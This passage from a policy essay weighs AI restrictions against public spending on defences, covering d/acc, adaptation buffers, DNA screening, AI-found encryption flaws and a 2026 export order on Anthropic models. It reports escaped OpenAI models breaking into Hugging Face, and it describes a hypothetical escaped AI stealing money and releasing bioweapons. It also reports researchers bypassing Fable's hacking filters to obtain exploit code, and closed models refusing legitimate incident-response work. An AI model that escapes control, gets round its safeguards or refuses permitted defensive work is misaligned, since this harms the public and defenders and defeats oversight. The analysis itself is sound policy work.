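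Both conclusions can be right. If a defense needs three years and the dangerous model is one year away, people will be exposed for two years unless something delays the model. Restrictions might shorten that gap, but a law that delayed only American developers would shorten it very little if a foreign open-weight model arrived a few months later. The time needed to build defenses is a reason to begin early and with whatever works fastest. For example, a utility can install an existing software update long before it can rebuild its control system.

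### Whether spending would excuse inaction

Some advocates worry that money for defense would let politicians claim to have dealt with AI while leaving dangerous releases unrestricted. Amodei makes a related point in response to skeptics who think society can block biological weapons by means unrelated to AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. He supports mandatory screening, but as "a complement to guardrails on AI systems, not a substitute." He notes that American law did not require screening when he wrote, and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

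The worry that defensive funding will replace regulation has some basis, because Narayanan and Kapoor want defenses in place of lasting restrictions, and a politician who dislikes regulation could use their argument. But Amodei gives no example of a legislature that funded defenses to avoid regulating AI. It is just as easy to imagine a government that passes a testing law and then neglects its hospitals' software. In Amodei's own example, both the defense and a law on guardrails were missing, which suggests that a legislature may do neither. A legislature could reduce the risk of doing only one by putting testing rules and defensive funding in the same bill, which is roughly how Anthropic arranged its framework.

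### Defenses against a system that outthinks its makers

MIRI's most serious objection concerns loss of control and has little to do with terrorists. Its researchers expect companies to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every strategically important task, without knowing how to control it. Such a system could find weaknesses that no human had thought of and adapt to each new defense. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escaped AI that copies itself to scattered data centers, steals money to pay for them, takes over robots and uses them to release several biological weapons. Defenses designed for foreseeable attacks might not help much against such an AI. MIRI therefore objects that light regulation, with or without defensive acceleration, "does nothing to address the loss of control risks."

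This objection concerns loss of control, not misuse. Defenders can counter misuse by stopping the person with the harmful aim, but when humans lose control, the opponent is the AI system itself. Barnett and Scher rate a hypothetical American government project to build superintelligence as low risk for misuse, because it would keep the technology from terrorists, but high risk for loss of control. By their reasoning, keeping model weights secret would not prevent loss of control, and neither would vaccines. The objection supports limits on what anyone may build, but it supports limits on open releases only insofar as nobody can shut down every copy of a downloaded model.

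Open-source advocates mostly respond to the argument about misuse. Phishing filters and bug-finding tools are meant to protect against human attackers of ordinary ability. In the July open letter, which Willison quotes, the signers argue that open weights let many researchers examine how models behave and "develop safeguards." Such research could help people learn to control AI, but it would not stop a system that had already escaped. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the forecast itself, and a larger biodefense budget would not settle that disagreement.

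Ordinary defenses may still help against escaped systems less capable than the one MIRI fears. Hugging Face's staff, for instance, managed to reconstruct the July break-in by escaped OpenAI models. The AI that Hendrycks imagines needs computers, money and laboratory materials, and defenders can make each of these harder to get. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be before such measures stopped working. Anthropic calls this part of the resilience agenda "less mature" and suggests research on detecting, containing and shutting down AI systems that act outside their developers' control. It doesn't list measures for governments to fund, as it does in its biological and cyber proposals.

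## What have people from both camps agreed on?

Some people from both camps have signed the same documents. They want AI developers to disclose more about safety, governments to learn enough to test AI models, and organizations to secure critical infrastructure quickly. But the most detailed of these documents, a joint essay from 2025, doesn't propose public funding for defense or mention open-weight models. People also agree less on who may use a defensive tool or see a dangerous finding, as in a dispute over encryption in December 2026.

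### Protective technology first

Both camps can accept what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A society that cannot stop a dangerous invention may still influence which defenses exist by the time it arrives. Because the goal is relative speed, supporters of restrictions can apply the idea partly by delaying dangerous technologies, while supporters of open models can apply it entirely by speeding up protective ones.

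Choosing which defensive technologies to accelerate is difficult because some also help attackers. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* (2025), the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange warns that protein design software helps someone who wants to make a disease worse about as much as it helps a vaccine developer. He argues that equal help leaves defenders behind because biology already favors attackers. He prefers microbial forensics, which can show whether someone engineered a pathogen and perhaps which laboratory made it. Forensics could deter an attacker who fears discovery, and it is no use for making a weapon.

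Moulange complains that developers often stop after publishing a tool. A vaccine-design tool posted online with poor documentation protects no one if vaccine makers don't use it, so a government that pays only for published software may get very little defense for its money. He wants funders to check beforehand that defenders need a tool, give them early versions, and measure how much it helps them. Researchers already run randomized trials to see how much AI helps undergraduates with laboratory biology, and he would like similar trials with biodefense experts.

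### Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned a similar idea into a political program called d/acc. He wants to speed up technologies that favor defenders, as long as they don't give more power to a central authority. The "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralized and democratic, and "acc" is short for acceleration. Buterin introduced the program in a 2023 essay, *My Techno-Optimism*, and developed it in *d/acc: one year later* (2025).

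His map of defenses has four areas. Biological defense includes sewage monitoring, clean indoor air and vaccines that anyone with ordinary medical equipment could make from published instructions. Cyber defense includes formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its designer intended. For information defense, he likes Community Notes, a system on the social network X that lets users add context to misleading posts. Physical defense includes solar panels and batteries, which he says make communities more resilient as well as richer.

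Buterin illustrates the biological part with an imagined outbreak in 2042. Air filters already slow the virus, and 60% of people put on a mask when a pocket tester detects it and stay home if they are infected. Together these measures end the outbreak. He gives no infection rates, but made-up numbers show why he needs both the filters and the other precautions. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, filters prevent half of those infections, and masks and staying home prevent 60% of the rest. Filters alone would leave two new infections per person and the other precautions alone would leave 1.6, but both together would leave 0.8, so the outbreak would shrink.

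Unlike many other supporters of defense, Buterin dislikes central control. He argues that central authorities can be dangerous themselves, and cites the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that COVID-19 is airborne. He also criticizes people who decentralize technology without caring whether it favors attackers, because a frightened public may give permanent power to whoever promises protection. Decentralization has practical limits, though, since a household can run a solar panel without permission but needs a large industry to make one.

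Tools that nobody controls are often hard to sell, so Buterin has spent years on ways to fund public goods without letting officials choose which projects get money. One method he worked on, quadratic funding, tops up small donations from a pool of money, so that broad support counts for more than one rich donor. In its standard form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, of which the pool pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the pool adds nothing.

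Buterin concedes that critics have a point when they call this method a popularity contest. Projects with many visible users attract donations, while an obscure software component that thousands of programs rely on may get none. That is a serious fault in a method for funding defense, because attackers look for neglected components. Under Buterin's newer proposal, deep funding, jurors answer narrow questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to project C. AI models estimate the answers to the remaining comparisons, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight. Neither method requires a government, although a government could supply the money.

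### The restrictions Buterin would accept

The criticism Buterin found most persuasive came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that the defenses he proposed might take half a century to be ready, while superintelligence might arrive in about six years, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous technology. His first essay had no specific plan for that.

In the second essay, Buterin first proposes legal liability, mainly for people who use AI to cause harm, but also for the companies that build and offer it. He suggests extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over during a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure their computers. This would be hard on a school district that cannot afford a security team, so the rule would be fairer if public money paid for some of the repairs.

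If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that shuts it down unless three signatures from major international bodies arrive every week. Nobody could authorize one machine without authorizing all of them, so a government could not exempt its own army. Consumer devices would be unaffected. Buterin regards liability and this pause as stopgaps, because he expects whatever needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years. The pause would be meant to give people time to finish the defenses.

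This puts Buterin between the camps. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety tests for the most expensive models. Buterin denied that it threatened open source, but he thought its threshold of $100 million in training costs would become outdated, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for $6 million. His essays show that one person can hold both positions, but not that the camps agree.

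### A joint essay by rival forecasters

In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published an agreement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, whose forecasts they dispute. These three had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought the group together after participants at a workshop had tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the next few years.

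They support the following measures whichever forecast turns out to be right:

- Developers of the most capable models should have to disclose their safety measures.
- Independent auditors should evaluate models during and after training.
- Whistleblowers and independent safety researchers should have stronger legal protection.
- Governments should hire people who can evaluate models and coordinate defenses that AI companies cannot install themselves.
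- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- Defenders should use AI against cyberattacks and other threats.

The disclosure rule and the audits matter most, because they show that Narayanan and Kapoor accept some obligations for developers even though they reject nonproliferation. Kapoor and colleagues say much less about defense and don't ask governments to pay for it. They also leave out open weights, the subject that divides the camps most. They came together as forecasters who disagree about the speed of change, and someone who expects rapid change need not oppose open weights.

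Recent progress has made one of their shared forecasts look doubtful. They all expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. By December 2026, researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. People took part in that work, so it doesn't refute the forecast, but it suggests that AI may make discoveries independently sooner than they expected. Faster progress could bring the two groups closer, since Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if AI could match top humans at virtually everything within a decade, it would not be a normal technology.

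It could also expose a deeper disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on controls that limit what an AI system can do, whatever its aims. The *AI 2027* group expects such controls to fail as systems become superhuman, and AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that control is enough without alignment (training AI to share human values).

### A proposed compromise and a joint letter

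Özcan and colleagues offer a more detailed compromise on open weights. Most models could remain free to download. Vetted researchers could download riskier ones under rules like those for medical databases, and nobody would release models that could not be made safe to release. Governments would also build teams to detect AI-assisted attacks and rehearse responses to them. This preparation must "reinforce, not replace" the rules on release. All three authors work at one Brussels think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, so their plan is a proposal to both camps, not an agreement between them.

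Companies have found it easier to agree about hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks and urged them to secure critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Microsoft hosts the July letter defending open weights, which Anthropic, a supporter of mandatory testing, had not signed. Companies from both camps can agree on cyber defense because they all have their own systems to protect.

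### Open tools, trusted defenders and surveillance

People who agree that defense is needed may still disagree about whether the tools should be open. Buterin regrets that companies own the leading projects in vaccines and medical devices, because he thinks secrecy makes the public trust them less. Moulange sees good reasons for keeping some defensive work inside national security agencies, and warns that many AI tools for biology could help attackers. The answer probably depends on the tool. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a published air filter design, but might learn a great deal from published software that predicts how a virus could evade vaccines.

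Moulange wants biodefense experts to get the strongest AI models first. In 2025 he complained that many colleagues working on pandemic preparedness had not benefited from any special program at a major AI company. OpenAI took a step in this direction in September 2026, when it decided to limit its Astra model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. But this left a company to choose which defenders to trust. Open-source advocates can reply that nobody needs permission to run an open-weight model. That helped Hugging Face's staff when closed models refused to analyze a break-in at the company, but attackers don't need permission either.

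Some defenses also involve watching people. The air testers in Buterin's imagined outbreak collect health data from thousands of participants, so he would protect it with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. He rejects a hypothetical world in which everyone wears a tag that uploads video and audio for computers to inspect. Özcan and colleagues propose something in between, with closer oversight of laboratory equipment and of the materials for chemical and biological weapons. A pause in computing might also need some surveillance, since one way to enforce it is to register industrial hardware and verify its location.

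### The dispute over AI and encryption

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published two cryptographic attacks that they had found with an AI model. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature method, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, thought the timing could not be better, because the world was just moving to new encryption methods and people could test them thoroughly before relying on them.

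The next discoveries did affect systems in use. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet, and both companies told the American government. The National Security Agency (NSA) then asked them to pause this research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this account to a New York Times story based on unnamed sources.

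Accounts differ on whether all the companies complied. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes this as unclear. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report from the same day that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused.

On December 2 the NSA and two other federal agencies revealed that AI companies had made such discoveries, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat." The NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to resist future quantum computers. Its guidance told operators to find and remove several older methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, endorsed the faster move that day (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite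 Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*), and supporting it did not require settling the argument over open weights.

How much to disclose and whether to continue the research were harder questions. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to repair their systems (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, December 4, 2026). She opposes slowing research because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She also credits the strength of modern encryption to decades of open attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field's reputation, but foreign researchers could make the same discoveries regardless.

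Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in a joint statement the next day and announced no pause (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to their findings and would not publish their methods. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Both companies planned to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years early.

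Goldwasser's distinction is hard to maintain in practice. If the companies publish their methods, attackers can use them against everyone who has not yet switched to new encryption. If they don't, outside cryptographers cannot check that the replacements don't have the same weaknesses. The companies could show the methods to a few trusted experts, but someone would have to choose the experts.

The NSA was considering a system of that kind. According to Faisal, its proposals would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking research at AI companies, let the agency see important findings first, and limit commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses with AI. Such limits could prevent a bank from testing its own encryption, and they would be hard to enforce on a capable open-weight model.

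The sides in this dispute don't match the two camps. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases, yet it cited an argument against slowing research. The administration asked for a pause, yet it had exempted released open models from its own voluntary reviews. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Both camps have reason to object to the secrecy, because outsiders can't tell whether the agency is stopping dangerous models or merely inconvenient ones.

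## Do restrictions make defensive spending more useful or less?

Restrictions make defensive spending more useful when they give defenders time to use the money. They make it less useful if they would have prevented the danger without the spending, and they can cancel its benefit by depriving defenders of AI tools. The American government imposed a restriction in June 2026 that probably slowed defenders more than attackers.

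### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available. She thinks governments should use that time to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. The companies that warned about AI-enabled hacking in August 2026 had the same idea when they wrote of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," as Axios reported.

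The buffer ends because any given capability gets cheaper to reproduce, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue. Training the world's best model costs more every year, even as the cost of matching last year's best falls. If the cost of reproducing a model fell by two-thirds a year, a $100 million model would cost about $1.2 million to reproduce after four years. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

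Toner therefore distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A frontier target covers whichever models are the most advanced at the time, so a government can enforce the policy by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target covers one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, and a government would have to watch more people every year to keep that ability scarce. She imagines a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to scrutinize anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of it. Preventing terrorist misuse of AI is a fixed-capability target, so she expects indefinite nonproliferation to become more invasive and less effective.

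She accepts short delays. She values the current practice of keeping the newest models private while comparable open ones lag by months or years, and she thinks chip controls could realistically limit who builds the largest clusters. She also criticizes open-source advocates who argue that nonproliferation would fail but don't address the danger that remains. When she questions supporters of nonproliferation, many say they want a delay of only a year or two, which is close to her own view.

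Better forecasts can also lengthen the buffer by letting defenders start earlier. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. Mandatory testing could produce more such warnings and help governments decide which defenses to fund first.

Toner admits the buffer may be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also excludes loss of control from her argument, since people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Her objection to nonproliferation therefore doesn't refute MIRI's case for a halt, although falling costs would also be a problem for a very long halt.

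### A worked example

Two measures are complements if each is worth more when the other is in place, and substitutes if each is worth less. Restrictions and defensive spending can be either, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that after a dangerous capability first appears, it takes L months to spread, and defenses against it take T months to be ready. People are exposed for T − L months, or not at all if the defenses are ready first. With no new policy, L is 6 and T is 12. Spending cuts T to 8, and a restriction raises L to 9.

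| Policy | Capability spreads (L) | Defenses ready (T) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Spending only | Month 6 | Month 8 | 2 months |
| Restriction only | Month 9 | Month 12 | 3 months |
| Both | Month 9 | Month 8 | None |

If harm grows in proportion to exposure, the two measures are mild substitutes. Spending saves 4 months on its own but only 3 when the restriction is already in place, because exposure can't fall below zero. If defenses were very slow, with T starting at 24 months, the two measures together would still leave a gap, so spending would save its full 4 months with or without the restriction.

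Restrictions make defensive spending more useful if one attack would be catastrophic and someone is certain to attack during any period of exposure. Either measure alone would only cut exposure from 6 months to 2 or 3, which wouldn't prevent the catastrophe, while both together would end the exposure. Real attackers are less predictable. If each month of exposure carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, spending lowers the total chance by 17 percentage points without the restriction and by 14 with it. If the monthly chance is 20%, spending lowers the total by 38 points without the restriction and by 49 with it. The case for doing both is therefore strongest where attackers are likely to exploit any opening quickly.

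If a restriction could keep the capability scarce forever, L would be infinite and nobody would need to spend money on defenses against it. Falling costs make permanent scarcity unlikely for AI misuse. If a thief published the model's weights in month 6, a government that had spent nothing on defenses would again face 6 months of exposure.

### When a restriction slows defenders

In the example so far, a restriction delays only attackers. Suppose it also takes away a tool that defenders were using to find software flaws, which adds 3 months to T. The capability now spreads in month 9 and the defenses are ready in month 15, so exposure is 6 months, the same as without the restriction. If losing the tool adds 5 months instead, exposure rises to 8 months, which is worse than having no restriction.

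Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) analyzes this problem with a mathematical model. Withholding an AI model delays only people who can't get an equivalent elsewhere. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the weights, distill a hosted model or buy access through an intermediary, but a small hospital usually can't do any of these. Commey shows that withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. That advantage alone doesn't justify releasing a model, because a release is irreversible and also helps opportunists who would never have found a substitute.

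Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, and wider ranges raised the share for permanent control to 32%. The effect of opportunistic misuse is more informative than the overall shares. Permanent control was best in only 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for such misuse, but in 38% in the highest quarter. This makes permanent control easier to justify for a model that could guide amateurs through making a pathogen than for one that finds common software flaws.

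A restriction may also slow defenders by taking away money and attention. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors could divert political and financial resources from upgrading cyber infrastructure. But an alarming model can also prompt a government to prepare. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, urged the Trump administration to respond to Mythos by hiring technical staff, building resilience and standardizing its tests of open models.

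### Giving defenders access first

A developer can avoid slowing defenders by giving them a restricted model before anyone else. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends this differential access and suggests starting with "keystone defenders," mature organizations that much of the digital world depends on. They could use the model to find flaws in their software before shipping it, which would shorten or avoid the usual wait for patches.

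*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the competition between attackers and defenders as a race over software flaws. An attacker only has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. In the model, when both sides moved from GPT-4o to the far more capable Mythos Preview together, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and defenders were hardly better off. Giving defenders Mythos Preview first made attacks nearly a quarter less frequent than releasing it to everyone at once. Withholding a new model from everyone does not give defenders this head start.

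The best head start in Landolt and colleagues' main example was about 168 days, but they assume that attackers can't get an equivalent model during that time. They also took the success rates for each step from a panel of AI-simulated experts instead of measuring them. Commey assumes attackers can find substitutes. If defenders take two years on average to deploy their protection and attackers take three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start works only 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely barely helps.

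Putting other numbers into Commey's formula gives an estimate of what public money could add. If spending cut the average deployment time to three months, the one-year head start would work 50% of the time. If a restriction instead made attackers take a year to find a substitute, it would work 26% of the time. With both measures, it would work 79% of the time. Spending therefore adds 39 percentage points on its own and more than 50 alongside the restriction, so the two are complements in this race.

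Giving defenders early access to a model works best against hacking. Just Security points out that defenders can use the flaws AI finds to patch software at scale almost as easily as attackers can use them to break in, and that other dangers may need different responses. A vaccine developer with early access, for example, would still need to run clinical trials and manufacture the vaccine.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

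On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for defenders. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either version to foreign nationals (Kahn 2026). Khawam explains that the company needed a license to give access to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

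The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's filters and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could also produce the demonstration. If that is right, the order did not delay attackers who wanted this ability, but it interrupted defenders' work. In the worked example, L would stay the same while T increased.

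Outside security professionals agreed with Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signers on June 14, including security executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, and SC Media later reported more than 100. The signers wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Stamos added that demonstration code can give hackers a blueprint but also helps security teams understand what to protect.

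The signers had a strong case about Fable's ordinary abilities. Their argument would be weaker if someone had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, because Stamos himself said that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. The Zhipu model that roughly matched Mythos Preview was not reported until September, so a restriction on Mythos-level abilities might have given defenders a few months. But the June order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, even though the Amazon report concerned Fable.

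In late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interpreted the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could limit powerful hacking abilities to benign users.

The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both versions four days later. Fable returned worldwide on July 1 (Bove, 2026). The public had lost access for less than three weeks, so the direct damage to defenders was probably limited. The order may have had a more lasting effect through the filter that Anthropic trained in response. The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often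 during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called for a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a law could exempt vetted defenders from the start, which would have avoided much of the problem in June.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2

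Company safeguards can slow defenders even when the law does not. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's escaped models, closed models refused to help. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company blamed filters that "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." The closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Fable's stricter filter may have contributed to the refusals, although its filters were already unusually broad at launch.

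Running the open-weight GLM 5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines solved the problem and kept the attackers' data, including the passwords and access keys in it, inside the company. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders in the middle of an attack can't risk having a tool refuse to examine malicious code or a provider flag their account. Sacks concluded from the incident that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue.

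Sacks has a point when a freely available model does the job as well as the American one, because a filter on the American model then hinders defenders more than it hinders a determined attacker. His argument doesn't apply to abilities that only closed models have. Limits on public release would not have stopped this attack, because the attackers included an internal OpenAI prototype that the company never intended to release. But a ban on capable open-weight models could have left Hugging Face without its fallback.

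Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models. It advised defenders to choose and vet a capable model before an attack, one they can run on their own equipment. A technology company can afford this more easily than a hospital or a school district. Governments could pay for shared machines and trained staff to help such organizations, or require developers of closed models to approve incident responders in advance. Advance approval would cost taxpayers less, but a hospital that had never applied would still face the filters during an attack.

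## What can biodefense money buy?

Biodefense money can buy protection at every step of a biological attack, but some protections are ready far sooner than others. Respirators and air filters work against any airborne pathogen, so governments can buy them before an attack. Most drugs and vaccines can't be made until scientists know which pathogen they are fighting. Of the biological defenses, both camps most clearly endorse screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening needs little public money because it is mainly a rule that DNA suppliers pay to follow.

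An attacker has to learn how to make a pathogen, get the materials, and then make and release it. To cause a pandemic, the pathogen must then spread from person to person faster than people can respond. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sorts the defenses into prevention, detection, attribution (finding out who was responsible), readiness and response, and resilience. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes an analysis with nine layers of defense. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but it mostly can't stop a state program, which other countries have to deter.

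| Step | Defense | Must scientists know the pathogen first? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting materials | Screening of DNA orders | Mostly, because software compares orders with known threats |
| Early spread | Sequencing of wastewater and travelers' samples | No, if laboratories read all the genetic material |
| Infection of more people | Respirators, ventilation, filters, far-ultraviolet light | No |
| Illness | Broad-spectrum drugs | Partly, because each drug works on some families of pathogen |
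| Later waves | Vaccines | Yes |

### How much AI helps beginners

AI could help an attacker most at the first step, by supplying knowledge that used to take years of training. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Answering questions is easier than growing a virus, so researchers also tested what beginners could do in a laboratory.

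*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-2025 trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resembled making a virus. Half could use leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

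Beginners gained far more on tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The AI models often did better alone than when a novice was using them, so the novices were not yet getting all they could from the models. Nearly 90% of these novices said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

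One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another. It reviews transcripts from the 2025 laboratory trial and finds that the models often gave wrong advice, even on steps that needed no manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find that AI helps beginners more, though nobody can tell how much more without running it.

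Current models have limits in biology. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. This weakness also affects defenders, since vaccine developers have to choose experiments too.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters consulted by the Forecasting Research Institute thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. The 2025 result is far below that level, but it is more than a year old. Governments could pay to repeat the trial with each new generation of models, which would cost very little compared with a vaccine program and would show how much of the adaptation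 buffer was left.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA online. A supplier that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is a legitimate researcher. If the software flags an order, an employee investigates before anything ships. Some screening software is free, so the main expense is usually staff time.

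Screening works only if most suppliers do it well. In the MIT test that Amodei cited, 36 of 38 suppliers filled a dangerous order, which suggests that many did not. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting those targets would not guarantee that screening stops most attackers, because an attacker can choose where to buy. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep it hard for outsiders to tell which suppliers are careless.

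Screening programs recognize a dangerous protein by its resemblance to known ones, but AI design tools can now rewrite a protein so that it looks different and might still work. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used open-source design software to produce such variants on a computer. Existing screening tools could not detect the variants reliably and missed thousands. According to Horvitz, in *The Paraphrase Project*, the researchers then worked with four commercial DNA suppliers to develop updates for the screening tools.

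After the updates, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, the trade publication GlobalSpec reported. That figure covers the variants judged most likely to keep working, but these existed only as computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said it is harder to predict the danger of artificial proteins that don't correspond to any known threat. Screening software will need regular updates for as long as design tools keep improving, much like antivirus software.

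The study is some evidence for the open-source advocates' view of defense. Nobody could have recalled the design software because it was already public, but defenders could repair the screening tools. They also found the flaw first and could send suppliers a fix within months, an advantage that is rare in biology.

### The law on screening

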